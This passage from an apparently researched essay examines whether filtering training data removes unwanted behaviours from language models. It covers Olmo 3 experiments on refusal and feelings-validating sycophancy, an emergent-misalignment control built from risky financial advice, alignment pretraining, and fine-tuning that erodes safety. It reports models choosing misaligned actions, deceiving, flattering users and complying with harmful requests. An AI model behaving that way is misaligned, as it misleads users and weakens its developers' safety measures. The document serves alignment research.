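For each behaviour, several methods ranked every record by how much it seemed to contribute. One method used a language model to score each record, another used a probe (a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations), and the rest compared activations or gradients. The researchers deleted the top 10% of records, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained from the same starting point and asked each new model 100 questions. For each filtered model, they also trained a control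 after deleting the same number of records at random.

For most behaviours, targeted deletion worked no better than random deletion, whichever method ranked the records. For example, deleting 2,500 records chosen to reduce the phrase "your feelings are valid" did not make the model say it any less often. Fewer than 0.2% of all the records, or about 50, contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". At least 98% of the deleted records therefore lacked the phrase, and the developer would have lost them for no benefit.

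Deleting the records that the probe linked to ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but only because training had largely failed. The resulting model scored like the starting model on everything else too, so it had hardly learned to be an assistant.

Refusal was the real exception. Both the probe and the language model found records whose removal made the model refuse less.

Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned a model only on coding problems. It still leaned liberal and presented both sides, although coding problems presumably contain little of either. It also used bold type and validated feelings, but less strongly, and it did not refuse more often. Refusal returned when they added the records most associated with it to the coding data. In another test, they kept every record but removed the bold markers from the text, and the model used bold as often as before. This last result is surprising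 and needs replication.

### A control with a known source

The ranking methods might have been bad at finding the right records. To check, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which they knew which records were harmful, by mixing 6,000 records of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on narrow bad advice like this can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to misbehave on subjects unrelated to finance. Each method then chose 6,000 records to delete.

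| How the 6,000 records were chosen | Bad records deleted | Good records deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Gradients | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

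Filtering with the judge eliminated the misbehaviour, with only 163 false removals. Filtering with the probe almost eliminated it, despite leaving 1,417 bad records in the data. The tools therefore work when there is a source to find, so broken tools are not a good explanation for the results on ordinary data.

When the researchers deleted records at random, misaligned answers fell by almost five percentage points, even though half of the remaining data was still bad. This is probably because the model trained on half as much data. Misaligned answers fell by a third with the gradient method, but about three-quarters of that improvement also appeared with random deletion, so it can't all be credited to the method's choice of records.

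The control also favored filtering because half of the records were bad and the researchers knew exactly how many to delete. If the bad source had made up 1% of the 25,000 records in the main experiment, deleting the top 10% would have removed at least 2,250 good records to catch 250 bad ones, even with a perfect ranking.

### Why most behaviours survived

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through faint traces spread across nearly all the data, in which case no small group of records is responsible. Or the model may have them before fine-tuning, as part of a general picture of how an assistant talks, which almost any fine-tuning on assistant data brings out.

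The researchers lean towards the second explanation for Olmo 3. Its midtraining data already included a dataset that the team later drew on for fine-tuning. When the researchers started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only the replies that worked as an assistant's answer, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the gap closed. A gap remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings, the three behaviours that coding data had revived least. But filtering clearly reduced only refusal, so a behaviour isn't necessarily removable just because it was newly taught.

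Starting from the model before midtraining was a fairer test of filtering. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially against validating feelings at the 10% level, but still less well than the researchers had expected.

The experiment was small. The fine-tuned model is an imperfect stand-in for the published Olmo 3 Think because it gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. Training an adapter on 1% of the data may also depend more on what the model already knew than full training would. The judge was instructed to ignore a record's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference, so a record could score highly without showing the behaviour. But those instructions had worked in the control, and the other methods, which didn't use them, failed on the same behaviours.

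*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to flag records in UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations, that seemed likely to push a model towards failures such as deception or sycophancy. In most cases, models trained without those records chose the misaligned option less often on multiple-choice questions. They showed little advantage over models trained on the full dataset in open-ended conversations, so the multiple-choice test alone would have overstated the benefit of filtering.

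*DataShield* (2026) studies how fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can make models less safe. The researchers took 10,000 records from each of two instruction datasets and deleted the 20% that seemed riskiest. Attacks succeeded less often on models trained on the remaining records, but some of these models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. The amount of safety that filtering could preserve also depended on the model, because training on the same full dataset barely affected Llama3's safety but badly damaged Qwen2.5's.

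### Filtering before later training

If a model's behaviour comes from earlier training, filtering the earlier data might work better. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text about AI. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and stories about malevolent machines. The team replaced the flagged documents with repeats of the others, so both models trained on the same amount of text.

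In each test situation, the model had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered data did so 31% of the time. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which narrowed the gap by an amount that depended on the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation).

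| Stage and system prompt | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 44.7% | 30.9% | 13.8 |
| After, no system prompt | 34.9% | 30.8% | 4.1 |
| After, "You are an AI assistant" | 41.0% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| After, "helpful" added | 40.3% | 32.5% | 7.8 |
| After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" | 33.5% | 27.7% | 5.8 |

Most of the benefit disappeared without a system prompt, but about 70% of it remained when the system prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant.

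Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Another model, trained on unfiltered text plus a small share (about 1%) of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well, chose the misaligned action 9% of the time before fine-tuning and 13% afterwards with no system prompt. Those documents covered the same situations as the test questions, which partly explains the size of the effect, but the rate was also low on questions from other sources. The filter also removed good portrayals of AI along with bad ones. On tests of traits such as narcissism, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one before fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned too little about how an AI system should behave and was answering closer to chance.

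Later fine-tuning also erodes the benefit of filtering in image models. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one image generator on datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. They then had each version generate 10,000 images, mostly from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. With 9.6% unsafe training images, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. This fell to 20.6% with the original collection's 1.2% and to 16.6% with none, so the generator can evidently combine safe elements into unsafe images. Fine-tuning on a small set of entirely safe, attractive images then raised the cleanest model's rate by 8.7 points, to 25.3%. That was still below the rate of the model with the most unsafe training data, which also rose, but the gap narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9.

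"None" in that experiment means none according to one classifier. Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers on the same 7.94 million images. The classifiers flagged 1.21%, 1.72%, 2.43% and 12.76% of them, which ranges from 96,000 images to about a million. The team also trained a model on only the images that all four had passed. Deleting the 96,000 images flagged by the most lenient classifier had lowered the rate of unsafe outputs by 4 points. Deleting another 1.15 million lowered it by 3 more, and 93% of those extra images had been flagged by only one classifier. Standard measures of image quality didn't change, though they have the same weakness as an average reward.

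### Where targeted removal works

Targeted removal has worked when a limited set of records taught the behaviour and those records could be distinguished from the rest. The risky financial advice met both conditions. Refusal in Olmo 3 did too, since coding data alone did not produce it and restoring the flagged records brought it back.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a version of OLMo 2 that began to comply with certain harmful requests during DPO on real preference data, after previously refusing them. A probe identified the pairs responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. The researchers knew which dataset to search because the change appeared during DPO.

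The results for OASST1, the OpenAssistant conversations, are less clear. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on this dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38% to 67% and its harmful outputs by about 2 percentage points. Training on only the "safest" 5% of the data produced a model that matched the capability of one trained on the full dataset, with a much lower score for harmful traits. Some of that reduction may come simply from training on less data.

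Filtering removes knowledge from a model more easily than it removes habits. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted medical text from pretraining data. For their largest models, the effect on medical ability was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in training computation. A model can't work out drug doses from recipes and code, but it can apparently pick up an assistant's habits from coding problems alone. Medical text is also easy to recognise. Rathi and Radford also found that deleting individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as deleting whole documents, with less harm to the models' other abilities.

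A developer can check the first condition before deleting anything from the final dataset by training a small model on a slice that contains none of the suspect records. If the behaviour still appears, as the liberal lean did after training on code, those records are not its only source. Deleting them would then remove any legitimate outliers among them and probably leave the behaviour in place.

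## Ways to remove defects and keep unusual records

Developers can usually remove a defect without deleting every record beyond one cutoff. They can test for the defect directly, adapt the limit to the request, repair the record, have someone read it, give it less weight or collect replacements. Each alternative relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

### Testing for the defect itself

A length cap catches runaway responses because they are long, but their defect is repetition, which a script can count. *JT-DA* (2025), which describes a model for analysing tables, removes a reasoning trace if it repeats the same content more than 20 times. This test would keep a 6,000-word contract but remove a loop of the same length. A script can also catch cut-off answers of any length by checking for the token that a model writes when it has finished.

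These tests work only when the defect has a recognisable form. A repetition count misses a loop that changes its wording each time, and it can delete a song with a long refrain. Padding is even harder to filter. The *JT-DA* developers discard traces in which too many words come from a fixed list of filler words, vague modifiers and contrastive conjunctions. But a model often writes "but" or "however" when it corrects a mistake, so this filter could also remove careful reasoning.

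### Limits relative to the request, the task or the model

A relative limit compares a response with the length the user asked for, as the filter on the LongWriter data did, or with other responses to the same kind of task. A developer might allow 500 tokens for a factual question and 10,000 for a contract. Limits set by task work only if the task labels are right. If a classifier labels a request for a contract as ordinary chat, the filter applies the chat limit and deletes the response.

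Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested relative and absolute length rules on reasoning data in *OpenThoughts*. They generated 16 answers to each question. One relative rule kept the 8 shortest and another kept the 8 longest, so the mix of questions stayed the same. An absolute rule removed any answer with a paragraph of more than 750 words. For each rule, they trained a model on 31,600 answers that passed the filter and compared it with a model trained on 31,600 random answers. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

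| Answers kept | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| 8 shortest per question | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| 8 longest per question | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| No paragraph above 750 words | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| All 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |

The relative rules did about as well as random selection or better, while the paragraph rule lowered the score by 9.5 points on the code data. On the mathematics data, the paragraph rule barely changed the mathematics score (64.5 against 64.8) but cut the code score from 14.9 to 5.7. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed this drop. The team had GPT-4o-mini judge paragraph length instead of counting words, so some removals may have been mistakes. They ultimately used no answer filter because none clearly beat training on all the answers, although that comparison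 favoured the unfiltered data, which had twice as many answers.

A quality threshold can also depend on the model being trained. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, using small models that are now several generations old. Before each pass through the preference pairs, the model writes its own answer to every prompt. A reward model scores that answer and the pair's preferred response, and the method deletes the pair if the model's answer scores higher. A mediocre response to a hard prompt can therefore stay in the dataset as long as the model's own answer scores lower.

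The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH prompts, using model-written text for three-quarters of the responses. GPT-4o judged the trained model more helpful than its starting point in 62.8% of comparisons, against 54.3% for ordinary DPO. For harmlessness, the figures were 94.4% and 89.1%. The comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't show whether deleting the same number of pairs at random would also have helped.

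This method deletes pairs permanently and tests each surviving pair again before every pass. If a good pair has a 10% chance of being deleted each time because the model's answer happens to score higher, only about 35% of such pairs survive ten passes. Morimura and colleagues tried deleting a pair only when the model's answer won by a clear margin, but the average reward fell. That average does not show how the stricter original rule affected rare requests.

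### Repairing a record or replacing its response

Repairing a defective record keeps its prompt in the dataset, which matters most for hard tasks. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a paper on a family of coding models, found that a quality filter was removing many of the harder examples because they contained more errors. The team then ran the code in an isolated environment and had a model correct the failures, which kept more of the hard examples.

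The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* describes a similar loop for general instructions. A model rewrites a failed answer until a judge model accepts it, and the developers discard the record only after a set number of failed attempts. They use different models as writer and judge, since a judge may favour its own writing. For reasoning that had not finished after 30,000 tokens, they had the model complete each record with an answer and applied the masking method described earlier. This cut the share of overlong responses on GPQA Diamond from 18.2% to 0.2%. Accuracy rose on three of four tests and fell by 1.9 points on the fourth.

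Another option is to train on part of a long record. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on sub-segments of reasoning traces worked better than several ways of filtering or compressing the traces. This approach may suit reasoning traces better than contracts, whose later clauses depend on definitions at the start.

A developer can replace a weak response in a preference pair. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which presents a reward model for images and text, used GPT-4o to rewrite preferred responses that scored poorly. However, the new pair no longer records the original rater's choice. If most replacements come from one model, the reward model may also learn to reward that model's style.

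All these methods rely on the repairer having better judgment than the original author. A model that "corrects" a surprising but accurate answer, or rewrites a good dialect answer in standard English, removes a legitimate outlier just as deletion would. This loss is harder to notice because the number of records stays the same.

### Human review and lower weights

A filter can send flagged records to a person instead of deleting them. In the earlier policy example, the classifier flagged 2,930 of 100,000 conversations. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 98 hours and could save up to 1,980 acceptable ones. Liu and colleagues did not get satisfactory results from automatic curation alone, which suggests that some human review is worthwhile. Review fails when people have too many flagged records to read carefully, or when they follow guidelines that require them to reject the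 unusual ones.

A developer who can't review everything can give a doubtful record a weight below 1 in training. The record then keeps some influence whether or not the doubt was justified. For example, 100 contracts weighted at 0.3 count as much as 30 at full weight. But if training otherwise weights every token equally, a runaway response of 8,000 tokens weighted at 0.3 still has eight times the influence of an ordinary 300-token response at full weight. Lower weights therefore suit doubtful preference labels better than runaway responses.

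*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this idea on preference pairs with simulated label errors. As the errors became more clear-cut, the method detected more of them (from 70% to 98%) and wrongly flagged fewer correct pairs (from 1.2% to 0.5%). The researchers tuned it on clean validation data, which few developers have. When 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on an irrelevant feature of the responses, no method recovered the true preference. A sincere dissenter's label can also look like an error, in which case it would lose weight.

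Evidence on temporary and permanent removal comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning-Zone Energy*, had a model attempt each problem eight times and gave the problem a score:

E = (1 − p₀) · 4p(1 − p) · (1 + 0.3m)

Here p is the current share of correct attempts, p₀ is the share at the start of training, and m measures recent improvement. The middle term is highest when half the attempts succeed. It is zero when all succeed or all fail, because the model then has no better and worse attempts to compare. At each step the model trains on 40% of the problems, favouring those with high scores. In the main version it keeps attempting the others, so a problem that was too hard can return once the model starts to solve it.

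The table gives average accuracy on three tests.

| Problems used in training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.6% | 47.5% |
| 40% by score, chosen again at each step | 37.9% | 50.0% |
| Random 40% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Filtered once before training, best of three versions | 35.3% | 47.1% |
| Permanent removal during training | 29.4% | 42.5% |

Permanently removing problems gave the worst results, and allowing them to return gave the best. But the permanent version, Reinforce-Rej, is also a different training algorithm, so permanence may not explain the whole gap. Each figure is the best result from any point in training, and one of the tests has only 40 problems.

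Cui and colleagues call their method soft reweighting, although it still leaves out 60% of the problems at each step. It is soft because they add random noise to the scores. At the published noise level, a problem with a top score is only about three times as likely to be drawn first as one with a score of zero.

### Collecting new examples

If a filter has removed nearly all records of some kind, the remaining option is to collect more. For subjects with little data, the Hermes 4 developers had a language model divide the subject into parts, divide those again, and write example prompts for the smallest parts. For contracts, this might produce separate prompts for leases, loans and building work. The method depends on the model identifying what is missing, but it will probably list the obvious kinds of contract and omit the odd ones that made the original records valuable.

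We have little direct evidence on which alternative best protects legitimate outliers in alignment data, because researchers mostly measured mathematics, code or average preference scores in these experiments. A better test would train separate models after deleting, repairing or down-weighting the same flagged records, then compare the models on the kinds of request those records contained. Meanwhile, developers can audit their own filters.

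### An audit of 50,000 records

Suppose a developer collects 50,000 records and labels each by task before filtering. A length cap removes responses above 2,000 tokens, a policy classifier removes suspected violations, and reviewers then read everything that remains. A log of the removals gives this invented table:

| Task | Collected | Length cap | Policy classifier | Manual review | Kept | Keep rate |
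|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 40,000 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 38,800 | 97% |
| Code | 7,000 | 210 | 20 | 120 | 6,650 | 95% |
| Health | 2,000 | 20 | 280 | 100 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Long documents | 1,000 | 570 | 10 | 20 | 400 | 40% |
| All | 50,000 | 1,000 | 710 | 840 | 47,450 | 94.9% |

The filters have removed 60% of the long documents and 20% of the health records, although the overall keep rate looks harmless. These two groups may contain more defects than other records, so their low keep rates don't prove that the filters are wrong. To check, the developer has new reviewers read 100 removed records from each group and 100 from the rest.

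If a share p̂ of n sampled records is good, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true share:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, it is a 95% interval. Multiplying its endpoints by the group size gives a range for the number of false removals.

| Removed records | Number | Good, out of 100 read | Estimated false removals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
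| Long documents, by the length cap | 570 | 80 | 456 | 405–494 |
| Health, by the policy classifier | 280 | 60 | 168 | 141–193 |
| All others | 1,700 | 10 | 170 | 94–296 |

The first two groups make up a third of the removals but almost four-fifths of the estimated false removals. The intervals account only for sampling error, so they would be too narrow if the reviewers made mistakes.

The developer changes one rule at a time, so that any difference has one cause. Under the new first rule, a response longer than 2,000 tokens fails only if it repeats a 30-token sequence at least 20 times or has no ending. This rule removes 110 long documents instead of 570. Of the 460 documents it no longer removes, the policy classifier removes 130 and reviewers reject 10, so 320 reach the final dataset. The keep rate for long documents rises to 72%.

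### How the order of filters changes the counts

The policy classifier had seemed almost harmless to long documents, with 10 removals. It would have flagged another 150 from the start, but the length cap had already deleted them, and the log counted each record only under the first rule it failed. Running the original filters in a different order changes the counts for long documents without changing which documents survive:

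| Rule | Removals with the cap first | Removals with the classifier first |
|---|---|---|
| Length cap | 570 | 420 |
| Policy classifier | 10 | 160 |
| Manual review | 20 | 20 |
| All | 600 | 600 |

The developer can fix this by running every automatic rule on every record and logging all the results before deleting anything. The log would show that 420 long documents failed only the length cap, 10 failed only the classifier and 150 failed both, so loosening the cap alone would not have kept those 150.

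The order of filtering steps can also change which records survive when a rule calculates its limit from the data. *SEER* removed invalid outputs before calculating its length limit. In the earlier example of seven responses, deleting the 2,000-token response first would lower the limit (the median plus one MAD) from 350 tokens to 300.

### Comparing the trained models

A better keep rate matters only if it leads to a better model. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared popular ways of selecting instruction data in *Chasing Random* and found that they often failed to beat random selection consistently. Selecting the data could also cost more than training on all of it.

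*TRIM*, an ICLR 2026 study, compares three ways of choosing training records at an equal number of tokens. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 800,000 tokens from two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They chose the records at random, after removing near-duplicates, or after removing near-duplicates and then selecting for variety. Perplexity on held-out text differed by less than 0.2%, with random selection slightly ahead. The study did not test length caps, policy filters, manual review or performance on rare requests.

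Counting tokens makes a large difference in the audit. If responses above the cap average 4,000 tokens and all others 330, the original filters removed 5.1% of the records but about 22% of the response tokens. Deleting 5.1% of the records at random would leave far more text to learn from than the filters did, so the developer trains a second baseline without a random 22% of the records. The revised filters remove about 14% of the tokens, which is between the shares removed for the two baselines.

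The developer tests each model on 2,000 everyday requests, 400 requests for long documents and 400 health questions. The success rates might be:

| Training data | Everyday | Long documents | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filters | 82% | 42% | 70% |
| Revised first rule | 82% | 60% | 70% |
| Random removal, 5.1% of records | 79% | 56% | 75% |
| Random removal, 22% of records | 78% | 53% | 73% |

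With 400 prompts, two models must differ by about 6 or 7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The original filters clearly harmed performance on long documents, since both random baselines did better by more than that. The revised rule repaired the damage, but its lead over the first baseline could be due to chance. The gap on health questions could be too, although the sample of removed records gives a separate reason to examine the policy classifier next. Training each model several times from different random seeds would show how much the scores vary even when the training data stays the same.

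### What the documentation must state

An outsider can't repeat this audit from a total removal rate. Even counts for each step are not enough, as the unexplained loss of WildChat prompts from the Olmo 3 data showed. To judge the filtering, an outsider would need:

- the model's intended use, and the kinds of record that the developer does not want
- every rule in order, with its threshold, the version of any classifier and the reviewers' instructions
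- the number of records and tokens before and after each rule, for each task and language
- how many records failed each rule alone, and how many failed several
- whether the developer deleted, repaired, replaced or down-weighted the records that failed
- how many removed records people read, how often they agreed, and the estimated false removals with an interval
- test results for common and rare requests, next to a random-removal baseline.

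Some papers already report some of the effects of their filtering. *ProSR* (2026), on spatial reasoning in models that read images, gives keep rates of 51.2%, 41.5% and 38.6% for its three data sources, along with the average length of the reasoning before and after filtering. The average rose by 16% in one source, so the filter there favoured longer reasoning. *R3* (2025), on reward models, reports about 20,000 examples before filtering, 14,000 after the first filter and 4,000 after the second. It also trains models on both filtered sets, so readers can judge the second filter by its effect on the trained models.

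Publishing the removed records would help most. It would let researchers study, as Liu and colleagues suggest, why a pipeline removes particular records and how useful those records are. Where the text is private or dangerous, a developer can instead publish each record's task and length and the rules it failed.
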